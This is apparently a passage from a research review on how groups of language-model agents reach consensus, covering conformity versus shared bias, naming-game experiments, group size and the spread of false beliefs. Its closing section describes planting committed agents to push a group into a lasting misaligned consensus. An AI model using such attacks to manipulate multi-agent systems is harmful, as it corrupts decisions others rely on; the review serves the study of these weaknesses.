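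A result in *Martingale Score* (2025) seems to contradict the others. The paper measures entrenchment by whether a model's current belief predicts which way that belief will change. A rational agent's belief should not predict this, because it should already account for any foreseeable change. By this measure, models that used debate were less entrenched than models that reasoned step by step on their own, and they changed their beliefs by smaller amounts. Debate may therefore strengthen an initial opinion, but less than solitary reasoning would.

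## Tests that separate conformity from shared bias

Agents can become unanimous because they influence each other or because they share a strong preference, even if they ignore each other. To separate these causes, researchers have swapped the names of the options, started groups from different opinions, and asked agents again without showing them any peers. In these tests, shared bias explains much of the agreement. Agents also influence each other, but not always in a way that would produce a critical threshold.

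### Small models on a grid

De Nobili arranged copies of one small model in a square grid and gave each a state, yes or no. Opposite edges of the grid were joined, so every agent had four neighbours. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, listed its neighbours' states and asked, "What state would you like to have?" The agent could answer only yes or no. The grids ranged from 10 × 10 to 24 × 24 agents for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini 3.8B, and up to 35 × 35 for Mistral 7B. The study took about a billion queries.

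In half of the runs, De Nobili swapped the two words, so that "yes" stood for the state −1 instead of +1. "Yes" won in both kinds of run, with about 90% of Llama agents and 83% of Phi agents saying it at the temperatures where opinion fluctuated most. If the agents had merely followed each other, chance would have decided which word a group settled on.

De Nobili also recorded how each reply depended on the neighbours and fitted a curve equivalent to this one:

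P(yes) − P(no) = tanh(h̃ + J̃·k)

Here k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no. With four neighbours, k is four times their average opinion, so K is 4J̃ and B is h̃. (This conversion is not De Nobili's, and neither are the probabilities calculated from it below.)

For Llama 3.1 8B at its lowest temperature, the combined influence of all four neighbours (K) is about 1.4, half the strength of the bias (B), which is about 2.8. With these values, an agent says yes more than 99% of the time when its neighbours are evenly split, and 94% of the time when all four say no. Even without the bias, the group would probably have stayed divided, because K is below the grid's threshold of 1.76.

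De Nobili puts the ratio of bias to conformity at about 8 for Llama, but this compares the bias with the influence of a single neighbour. He argues that agreement counts as evidence only when the ratio is about 1 or less, because the agreement then reflects influence between the agents. He is right to warn about biased groups, but agreement that comes from copying adds no evidence either.

Bias may dominate only with this prompt. The question has no content, so agents had little basis for choosing other than a preference for one word, and De Nobili reports that changing the prompt could dramatically change the balance between bias and conformity. In the response curves that De Marzo and colleagues fitted for Gemma 3 27B, the bias was weak enough on most opinion pairs for a unanimous group to override it.

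### How fluctuations grow with the size of the grid

De Nobili looked for a phase transition by measuring each group's susceptibility, which is the variance of |m| multiplied by the number of agents and divided by the temperature. If agents decide independently, the variance is inversely proportional to their number, so the susceptibility is the same on any grid. If they follow their neighbours, clusters of agents change together and the susceptibility is higher. At a phase transition, the clusters can become as large as the grid, so the peak susceptibility rises with grid size.

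Finite-size scaling measures how fast this peak rises with system size. In the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet on a grid, the peak grows as the grid's side length to the power of 1.75, so doubling the side makes the peak about 3.4 times as high. The table gives the exponents for the three models, with K and B at the lowest temperatures with estimates.

| Model | Exponent | K | B |
|---|---|---|---|
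| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 1.75 ± 0.13 | about 0 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ising model | 1.75 | 1.76 at the threshold | 0 |

Systems that undergo the same kind of transition should have the same exponent, whatever they are made of. Only Phi's exponent matches the Ising model's, and De Nobili considers this a coincidence because Phi agents hardly respond to their neighbours, so they cannot form the large clusters that produce the exponent in a magnet. He attributes Phi's sharp peak to its bias, which falls from 2.7 to almost zero by a temperature of about 0.3.

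This is a good reason to reject a magnet-like transition, but it does not explain the exponent. If Phi agents were fully independent, the peak would not grow with the grid, however quickly the bias fell. Either the fit missed some influence between neighbours, or runs at the same temperature differed from each other.

Differences between runs probably explain Mistral's exponent. At the temperature of its peak, |m| was about 1.0 in the ordinary runs and 0.5 in the runs with swapped words. Pooling the two sets gives a variance of about 0.06 whatever the grid size, so the susceptibility rises in proportion to the number of agents, giving an exponent of 2. For a 35 × 35 grid at T = 1.2, this calculation gives a susceptibility of 64, not far from the measured value of about 80.

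De Nobili instead attributes the exponent to small random fluctuations around a strong bias, but such fluctuations would give an exponent of 0. He also attributes the difference between the two sets of runs to the bias. But a swap that changes only which word stands for which state should produce mirror-image results no matter how strong the bias is, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

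The exponents are also uncertain because the grids cover a narrow range of sizes. Those for Llama and Phi come from grids with 10 to 24 agents per side, and Mistral's from grids with up to 30. Grids with an odd number of agents per side gave different exponents, especially for Llama, and De Nobili left those grids out of the final estimates.

### The dispute over temperature

Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises K fivefold in Okawa's formula, but De Marzo and colleagues found almost no change on the three opinion pairs they tested. In De Nobili's experiments, both K and B depended on temperature.

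This difference may arise because De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the lists and used random names in their prompts, although nobody seems to have tested this. De Nobili's agents saw only four states, which have 16 possible arrangements, so their prompts varied much less.

Suppose shuffling the names and their order makes the gap between the scores for A and B vary from query to query with a standard deviation of σ. K is then roughly proportional to 1/√(T² + 0.39σ²). For K to change by less than 10% between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, σ must be at least 1.7. A shift of one standard deviation would then be enough to multiply the odds of choosing A by 5.5. For an agent with K = 2, that is about 40% of the effect of replacing an evenly split list with a unanimous one. Shuffling could matter this much, but it would be surprising.

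The range of temperatures may also have been too narrow. With σ = 1.7, K would fall by only 9% between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, but by 42% between 0.1 and 1.5. (Both models also ran with a filter that removes very unlikely words before the draw. It affects only the ends of the curve and could not hide a fivefold change in its slope.)

A direct test would give an agent the same list in the same order many times at several temperatures, then repeat this with freshly shuffled lists. If the conjecture is right, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 will make the agent's log-odds about five times larger for the unchanged list and have little effect on the average over shuffled lists.

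Other experiments also suggest that conformity depends less on temperature than the formula implies. Hao and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 on difficult science questions made its answers less consistent but had no clear effect on how often it followed its peers. The share of answers that changed without peers rose from 39% to 47%. Of the answers that stayed the same without peers, 29% switched to a peer's answer at T = 0, 26% at 0.5 and 27% at 1.

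*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a similar check in an experiment where agents recommended songs from a list of 48. It compares the choices of agents under strong social influence with those of matched agents that chose independently. The difference between the two distributions, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, averaged 1.62 at a temperature of 1.0 and 1.75 at 0.7. It was larger at the lower temperature in seven of the eight models. The direction fits Okawa's theory, but the increase is only 8%, whereas K would rise by 43% if it were proportional to 1/T. (KL divergence need not rise in proportion to K, so this comparison is rough.)

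Temperature can strongly affect agreement even if it has little effect on conformity. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), groups of agents discussed which labels to give passages of text. Higher temperatures made first-round consensus less likely for every model, multiplying the odds by between 0.07 and 0.59. They also made delayed consensus more likely. Agents have little time to influence each other in a single round, so the early agreement at low temperatures fits a shared preference at least as well as it fits conformity.

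### Consensus by averaging

Some older models of opinion produce consensus without any threshold. In the DeGroot model, an opinion is a number, such as a rating from 0 to 100, and each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much agent i trusts agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion, the group always reaches consensus, though more slowly when influence is weaker.

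The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent attachment to the initial opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = γ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + (1 − γ)·xᵢ(0)

Here γ is the agent's openness to influence, from 0 to 1. If everyone trusts everyone equally, the differences between opinions shrink to 1 − γ times their original size. For example, two agents that start at 20 and 80 end at 32 and 68 if γ is 0.4, and at 44 and 56 if γ is 0.8. Agreement increases steadily with γ, with no abrupt change.

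Averaging also leads to a different consensus from strong conformity, because it preserves the group's mean opinion instead of amplifying the majority. If 60% of a group starts at 80 and 40% at 20, equal averaging brings everyone to 56, the starting mean. By contrast, an unbiased group that follows the tanh equation with K = 2 and starts with 60% of its agents choosing A ends with about 98% choosing A.

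*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen averaging models to discussions among agents. Five copies of a model spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" is, with starting stances from strongly positive to strongly negative. Another model scored the sentiment of their messages. The DeGroot model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, with a sum of residuals of 0.009, and Mistral Large worst, with 1.10. In the Friedkin–Johnsen fits, average openness to influence ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large.

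These fits are weak evidence that agents average opinions without being told to, because the prompt told them to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions. A good fit is also easy to get once the agents agree, because almost any weights then predict continued agreement. A stronger test would use weights fixed in advance to predict the outcome of a new discussion.

Yazici and colleagues ran such a test with groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. They told each agent how much weight to give its own opinion and calculated from the network how quickly disagreement should halve. The measured times closely matched this prediction. But the DeGroot model predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against with only 32% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

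The agents' own leanings predicted the outcome better. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while those that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. For veganism, the lean was the other way. The instructions also contributed to the agreement. When Yazici and colleagues removed the specified weights, the final disagreement was about twice as large.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separated the influence of other agents from three kinds of bias: towards the model's default view of a topic, towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and towards the view of the agent that opened the discussion. In conversations on 12 questions, opinions tended to converge quickly on a shared position. When Brockers and colleagues changed a model's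 bias by fine-tuning it on strongly opinionated statements, the shared position moved accordingly. This intervention is more direct evidence that bias affects consensus than a fitted curve is.

### Starting from different opinions

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) describes a test for whether a group averages its members' opinions or the model imposes its own answer. An experimenter starts groups at many different average opinions and plots the final average against the initial one. A slope of 1 with no shift means pure averaging, since the group's average stays where it started. If the model's own answer decides the outcome, the slope should be 0, because the final average is the same wherever the group starts.

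The test follows from the Friedkin–Johnsen model with one more term, a pull of strength η towards the model's own answer, p. If the agents' influence on each other is balanced, the group's average, M, changes as follows, with M₀ as the initial average:

M(t+1) = γ·M(t) + (1 − γ − η)·M₀ + η·p

When the average stops changing, M(t+1) equals M(t), which gives:

M = (1 − κ)·M₀ + κ·p, with κ = η / (1 − γ)

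The slope is therefore 1 − κ. If γ is 0.4 and η is 0.15, κ is 0.25, so the group moves a quarter of the way from its initial average to the model's own answer. Without influence between agents, it would move only 15% of the way. Averaging amplifies a bias by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), much as conformity does below the threshold in the tanh equation. So a debate that strengthens a weak bias is consistent with either theory.

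Yang applied the test to four models from 2026 that rated claims from 0 to 100. On four debatable issues, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups averaged their members' ratings, and the final average was within about 1.5 points of the initial one. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agents ended 46 points lower on average, close to complete rejection. DeepSeek V4 Pro groups fell 18 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash groups did not move.

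A rating cannot go below 0, which might distort results for claims that a model rejects completely. Yang therefore also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups of Qwen 3.7 Max agents reached this value whether they started at 15 or at 90, and GPT-5.5 and Claude groups nearly did. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started, even when that answer was false. Each combination had only three runs.

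Yang calls a consensus an artefact if it comes from the model's own answer, but here that answer is correct. The groups that actually averaged were the ones that kept a false consensus. The test therefore shows where an agreement comes from, but judging whether it is right takes other evidence.

These results also qualify a 2023 claim by Chuang and colleagues that consensus among agents comes from an inherent bias towards accuracy. In Yang's groups, such a bias appeared on settled facts but not on debatable issues, and not in every model.

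### One neighbour and many

Yang also measured the coupling gain, which is how much a single agent's opinion changes for each point of change in a neighbour's stated opinion. It was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

When Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number, the gain hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude. Part of what researchers measure as conformity may therefore be a general tendency to adjust towards any number in the prompt. That tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because in *LLMs Trust Their Own* the same answers had more influence when they came from the agent's own group.

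When all agents could see one another, even groups of Claude agents, which had the lowest gain, reached near-perfect agreement on the rating scale. For the models whose opinions shifted, Yang found that each new opinion depended on the agent's previous one and hardly at all on its initial one. This matches the DeGroot model, in which any positive influence is enough for consensus.

When six agents exchanged written arguments instead of numbers, however, the gain predicted the wrong result. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, while DeepSeek groups stayed divided despite DeepSeek's high gain. A better predictor was how far an agent moved when it read arguments from several peers who disagreed with it. This shift was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and close to zero for the other three models. Across 16 models, it correlated at −0.70 with the disagreement left at the end.

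This is a problem for averaging models as well. In those models, an agent that moves towards one neighbour must move at least as far towards several neighbours who share that neighbour's opinion. DeepSeek moved towards a single neighbour (with a gain of 0.27 even when the neighbour wrote an argument) but hardly at all towards a group. Across 15 models, those with a higher gain tended to respond less to groups, though the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The groups had only six to ten agents.

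The format of the answer may determine which theory applies. An agent that becomes slightly more favourable can change its rating from 50 to 55, but on a two-option question it has to choose a side. Its peers then see only a vote for A, however slight its preference. Forced choices could therefore amplify a majority among agents that would settle on a compromise if they gave ratings. Nobody appears to have compared the two formats with the same models and questions.

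### Answers that change without peers

Instability can also look like conformity. In debates run by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed its answers only about 10 percentage points more often after seeing its peers' choices than when it reconsidered without peers. But of the answers it kept when it reconsidered without peers, 29% switched to a peer's answer after it saw the peers' choices, which suggests a larger effect.

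The 29% may include some unstable answers, because an unstable answer can pass a single check by chance, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they checked each answer only once. A second check without peers would show how many of the supposedly stable answers change anyway. The 10-point difference can understate peer influence, because peers can also steady an answer that would otherwise have changed. Qwen3-Plus, for example, changed 74% of its answers without peers but only 48% after seeing its peers' choices.

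A more controlled experiment leaves little doubt that peers' answers influence an agent's own. Hao and colleagues selected 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered wrongly and, without peers, had answered the same way again. They then showed the agent four invented peer answers and varied only how many were right. The agent got 5.6% of the questions right when none of the peer answers were right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

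The results with one, two and three right peers correspond to a K of roughly 2 in the tanh equation, if each question is treated as a choice between the right answer and the peers' most common wrong one. That is above the mean-field threshold and much larger than the agent's bias on these questions, the reverse of what De Nobili found. But the 250 questions came from those on which the agents had disagreed, where their own preferences were probably weak. On most questions, all five agents had given the same answer before seeing any peer's answer.

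## Collective bias in large populations and the effect of group size

Agents can reach a consensus without seeing the majority opinion. In the naming game, each agent meets one partner at a time and remembers only its last few meetings. Groups of language-model agents still settle on a shared word, and they often favour one word over another even when a single agent with no history has no preference. Simulations of the game also use far larger groups than most debates do, so they show how bias changes as a group grows.

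### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

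The agent's prompt contains its last five meetings, with both players' choices and points, followed by a question about what the player should choose next. The prompt does not mention a group. The program shuffles the list of letters every time so that a habit of picking the first item cannot be mistaken for a preference for a letter.

The groups agreed on a letter although no agent had an incentive to agree with anyone but its current partner. With three of the models, groups reached consensus by round 15, where a round is long enough for each agent to play at least once on average. Groups of agents running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus in about the same number of rounds.

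Some letters won far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would each win about equally often. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which single agents already strongly preferred. With ten letters that did not include A, single Llama 2 and Claude agents had no significant preference in their first choice, but groups of them still favoured certain letters. This comparison is rough because the 20 runs for Llama 2 and 27 for Claude are spread over ten letters.

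A version with only two letters, Q and M, gives clearer results. None of the four models significantly preferred either letter in 5,000 to 10,000 first choices. Over 40 runs per model, however, groups of each model favoured one letter over the other.

### How memory creates a preference

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by measuring how Llama 3.1 70B chooses after different histories. With no history, it chooses M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

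When two agents meet for the first time and one says Q while the other says M, both lose points and nearly always switch. The agent that said Q chooses M next 95% of the time, and the one that said M chooses Q 99.5% of the time. Agents whose letters matched almost always repeat their choice. Averaged over the four possible histories, agents choose M 48.7% of the time in their second meeting, so there is still no clear preference.

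Now suppose both agents meet new partners and fail again. One has played Q and then M, the other M and then Q, and each time the partner played the opposite letter. The model chooses M 55% of the time after the first history, but Q only 15% of the time after the second. These histories are mirror images, so the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

The difference is smaller after one success and one failure. An agent that succeeds with Q and then meets a partner who says M switches 94% of the time, compared with 84% in the reverse case. Across the eight most common histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third meeting.

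Successful matches then reinforce the difference. When two agents meet at this stage, both say M in about 32% of cases and both say Q in about 19% (calculated from the 56.3%). Since agents keep a letter that has just worked, more agents stick with M than with Q, and later agents encounter M more often.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. Individual agents are unbiased in their first choice, but each agent responds unequally to mirror-image histories. Agents that have failed twice have seen one Q and one M, and they choose M about 70% of the time on average. They are therefore biased toward M when their peers are evenly split. A developer could detect this without running a group by showing one agent pairs of mirror-image histories. Asking the agent for its preference with an empty prompt would not reveal it.

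### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman". They tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which were old by late 2026.

Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so most of the groups were simulations. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, including an empty one. Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of choosing either word after every history. In the simulations, a program looked up the probabilities for an agent's history and used them to pick the agent's word at random.

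The preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compares this method with live agents. In one test with Phi-4 and a memory of three meetings, the simulated and live probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 histories, about as many as expected by chance. Live groups also showed the same effect of group size in the three cases tested. The simulations therefore seem to represent the models well in this game. They do not cover agents that reason before choosing, because the prompt asks for the choice first and the reason second.

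In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' first preferences in three ways:

- It amplified a preference. Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" even more often.
- It created a preference. Agents of both models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed a preference. Agents of both models initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay".

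The direction of the collective bias also depended on the model. Groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

In the simple naming game with a fixed individual bias, interaction only amplifies that bias and cannot reverse it. A reversal is possible among language-model agents because a model's first choice is separate from how it responds to past interactions. If a model starts with "straight" slightly more often but abandons it more readily after a failure, the second tendency can outweigh the first over many meetings.

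The words in this game are only labels for coordination, so a group that settles on "Mexican" has made no judgement about Mexicans. The results show that a group's preference can differ from its members' initial preference, but they are not evidence that such a group would discriminate in hiring.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Larger groups settled on the same word more often, as the table shows for GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African". The last column gives a rough calculation for comparison. It assumes that agents have a constant pull towards "African" and that the effect of chance shrinks with the square root of the group's size. It takes the strength of the pull from the result for 100 agents.

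| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98.1% (fitted) |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches can decide the outcome within a few rounds, but in a large group early luck averages out and the agents' common tendency prevails. The effect of size is non-linear because the share levels off near 100%. Going from 10 to 100 agents adds 26 percentage points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only two.

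Group size can also change the direction of a bias. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. Small groups often agree before most agents have much history, so the agents' first choices have more influence on the outcome.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues derive a mean-field equation that leaves out chance:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ·Pₖ(i, j)

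Here xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term removes agents whose history changes, and the double sum adds those that arrive at history k. Every group starts with empty memories, so the equation predicts a single path and outcome.

Above what Flint and colleagues call a critical size, all simulated groups that agreed chose the predicted word. The critical size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". It is not a sharp threshold like K = 1. If the probability of choosing the other word shrinks smoothly as groups grow, the size at which that word disappears from the results depends on the number of runs. By the rough calculation above, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of about 220 agents would choose "White",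 and fewer than one in 100,000 groups of about 420.

A group that always reaches the same outcome from an empty start may also have other stable outcomes. The stability table in the 2025 preprint shows whether a group that already agrees on a word would return to it after a small disturbance. The counts below are out of eleven word pairs.

| Model | Single agents' first choices | Groups of 24 | Pairs where both words are stable |
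|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to neutral | Mild bias | 11 |
| Phi-4 | Depend on the pair | Close to the simple naming game for six pairs | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | Close to neutral | Weak to strong bias | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Depend on the pair | Nearly always the same word | 2 |

Large GPT-4o groups would therefore always choose "African" from an empty start, but a group that already agreed on "White" could keep using it. This resembles the metastable state in the tanh model, where a consensus persists against the agents' bias. Llama groups have no such state for most pairs, so they would move away from the less favoured word on their own.

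Larger Llama groups more often failed to reach consensus on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more". According to the equation, neither "less" nor "more" is stable, so the group remains mixed.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Bias again appeared in groups of neutral agents and grew with group size, but it is still unclear whether reversals also occur.

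### Three claims about conformity and group size

In the naming game, group size cannot change how strongly an agent responds to others, because the agent's prompt includes at most five meetings. A larger group only reduces the effect of chance. In a debate where every agent reads everyone else's answer, a larger group also gives each agent more answers to read, which may change how strongly it conforms.

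The table shows what three claims about K and group size would mean for a model with K = 2 in a group of 20. The claims are that K grows in proportion to the number of visible peers (Okawa's formula), that it declines in most models as groups get larger (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and that it changes little or not at all (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). The last row gives the 2024 study's limit for unanimity, (ln N)/2.

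| | 20 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| K by Okawa's formula | 2 | 53 |
| K by the 2024 experiments (most models) | 2 | Below 2 |
| K by the 2026 measurements | 2 | 2 or slightly more |
| K needed for unanimity | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The two sets of measurements disagree less than they seem to. Even if K stays at 2, unanimity becomes unlikely above about 55 agents. At K = 3, this limit is about 400. The 2026 measurements therefore contradict the claim that conformity weakens with size, but not the claim that full coordination has a limit. Nor does this limit protect a large group from biased consensus. With 500 agents and K = 2, about ten would dissent at any time and the other 98% would agree. (As Flint and colleagues point out, the 2024 limit need not apply to their naming game, where agents only see one partner's choice at a time.)

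Differences between models may explain why conformity fell in the 2024 study but not in the 2026 study. An older model may lose track of a list of several hundred answers and so respond less to the majority answer. The questions also differed, and only the 2026 study estimated bias separately from conformity. Because the models and tasks changed together, separating their effects would require giving old and new models the same questions and lists.

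For a designer, the main danger of a larger group is that it follows a shared bias more reliably. If a group of ten agents chooses the favoured option 72% of the time, repeating the decision will show that the answer varies. A group of 1,000 may give the same biased answer every time, and the designer could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

### Whose word wins in a mixed group

All the groups above consist of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. They ran 108 trials for each of seven families, which included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.

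Their naming game differs from that of Ashery and colleagues in several ways. The labels are meaningless five-letter strings, agents earn no points, and only the listener remembers what the speaker said. Each agent's memory also starts with 20 copies of a label assigned to its model, rather than empty, so the group starts out divided into three equal camps.

In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. For Gemma 4, the largest model's label won 78% of trials. In groups with two models and two labels, Opus 5's label won 39 of 48 trials against Haiku 4.5's, and GPT-5's won 32 of 48 against GPT-5 mini's. In groups with three models of similar size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so none clearly dominated.

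Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model amplifies the majority in its own memory. They call this its assertion strength, w. If a share s of an agent's memory holds one of two labels, the agent says that label with probability:

s + w·s·(1 − s)·(2s − 1)

At w = 0, an agent says each label in proportion to how often it appears in its memory, like an agent in the voter model. At w = 3.44, the value for the largest Gemma 4 model, an agent whose memory is 60% one label says that label 77% of the time. Near an even split, the formula has the same slope as the tanh curve with K = 1 + w/2. The table gives the resulting values of K (the conversion is not from the paper).

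| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The larger models conform more, which agrees with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that larger models had a higher K on most opinion pairs. The most conformist model wins because it conforms to its own memory, which the experimenters have filled with its label. It keeps repeating that label while the smaller models' choices become more varied.

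The large model's influence therefore comes partly from its starting memory. If the experimenters filled that memory with another model's label, the same mechanism would lead the large model to keep using that label instead. The experiment shows that a large model retains its starting information more firmly, but not that its own judgement would prevail in the group. Minegishi and colleagues did not test questions with right answers or agents that exchange arguments.

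The explanation also comes from the runs it is meant to explain. The order of w matched the order of wins in all nine comparisons within the three families analysed. This match shows that the explanation is consistent with those results, but does not test it on new ones. The explanation works poorly for the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model won.

Group size made no clear difference here. With Gemma 4 and memories of 20 labels, the largest model won 69% of trials with 3 agents, 50% with 6, 53% with 12 and 83% with 24. Each figure comes from only 36 trials, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

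Developers who add smaller models to a panel may therefore do little to balance the bias of a large one. The theory of mixed groups suggests choosing models with different biases, but also implies that a model's influence depends on both how many copies of it there are and how it responds to the other models.

### Simulations with 10,000 agents

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) has the largest groups. Dhayalkar tested whether groups come to believe false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The eight models were all small, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and most were old by late 2026.

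The experiment had three stages. In the first, Dhayalkar gave each model a prior belief in a claim, as a percentage, along with a peer's belief, and measured the model's new belief. The tests covered 45 claims, seven levels of belief for both the model and the peer, and four ways of wording the peer's message. Including controls with no peer message, there were 73,080 measurements.

Next, Dhayalkar ran live groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four claims, two of them false. Finally, a program simulated groups of 10,000 for 30 rounds by applying the measured responses instead of running language-model agents.

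The table shows by how many percentage points one exchange changed the average belief of two agents, and what the simulated groups came to believe about false claims.

| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims | Simulated groups' view of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | Rejected |
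| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 2 9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | Rejected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | Rejected |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | Rejected |

The two smallest models became more confident in both true and false claims, so their agreement depended little on evidence. A steady rise of two percentage points per round would take a group from 50% to 90% belief in 20 rounds. Such a shift requires no critical threshold, because a small bias in the same direction accumulates over the rounds.

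The results for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B are harder to explain. Their average change on false claims was slightly negative, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated groups came to believe such claims. Live groups of these models also ended with average beliefs of 73% and 79%. This may be because the averages cover 15 false claims and all combinations of prior beliefs, whereas a group discusses one claim and spends most of its time in a narrow range of beliefs.

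This weakens Dhayalkar's recommendation to test a model in pairs, measuring its drift on known false claims, before using it in a group. Developers who looked only at the average drift would approve two of the four models whose groups adopted false beliefs. They would need to examine individual claims and levels of belief, or run a small live group.

The title's claim about networks also has a limited scope. In the simulations, network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average belief. But each agent heard from only one random neighbour per round, however many it had, so this result does not contradict Okawa's finding that agents reach a weaker consensus when they see fewer peers at once. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

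The wording of messages affected the groups' final beliefs more than the network did. With the same simulated network and starting beliefs, groups of Qwen2.5 3B agents ended at an average belief of 30% when peers used assertive language and 61% when they hedged.

These simulations do not show that groups of 10,000 are more prone to false beliefs than groups of 12, because Dhayalkar did not vary size systematically and ran the large groups for 30 rounds but the small ones for eight. The similar outcomes for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B suggest that 12 agents can be enough to reveal the problem.

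## Experiments with planted and persuasive agents

The theory predicts how many committed agents it takes to tip a group when those agents only repeat their answer. Planted agents can also argue for their answer, which makes their effect much harder to predict from their number alone.

### Adding committed agents and removing them

A group can keep an answer that its members are biased against if nearly all of them start with it. An attacker can rarely choose the starting answers, so De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether temporarily adding agents could make a settled group adopt and keep such an answer. In one test, 50 ordinary agents supported gender self-identification over biological sex classification. The experimenters then added 35 agents committed to biological sex classification. The ordinary agents switched to that answer and kept it after the committed agents were removed.

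In a second test, on renewable versus non-renewable energy, the experimenters added 225 agents committed to non-renewable energy, a much larger attack than in the first test. The ordinary agents still went back to renewable energy once the committed agents had left. Both results agree with the theory, in which the fitted conformity and bias allow a lasting misaligned state on the first topic but not on the second.

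Both attacks were very large. De Marzo and colleagues measure an attack by the ratio of committed to ordinary agents, which was 70% in the first test and 450% in the second. Committed agents therefore made up 41% and 82% of all agents. The two measures are close only for small attacks, such as a ratio of 10%, which is 9% of the total.

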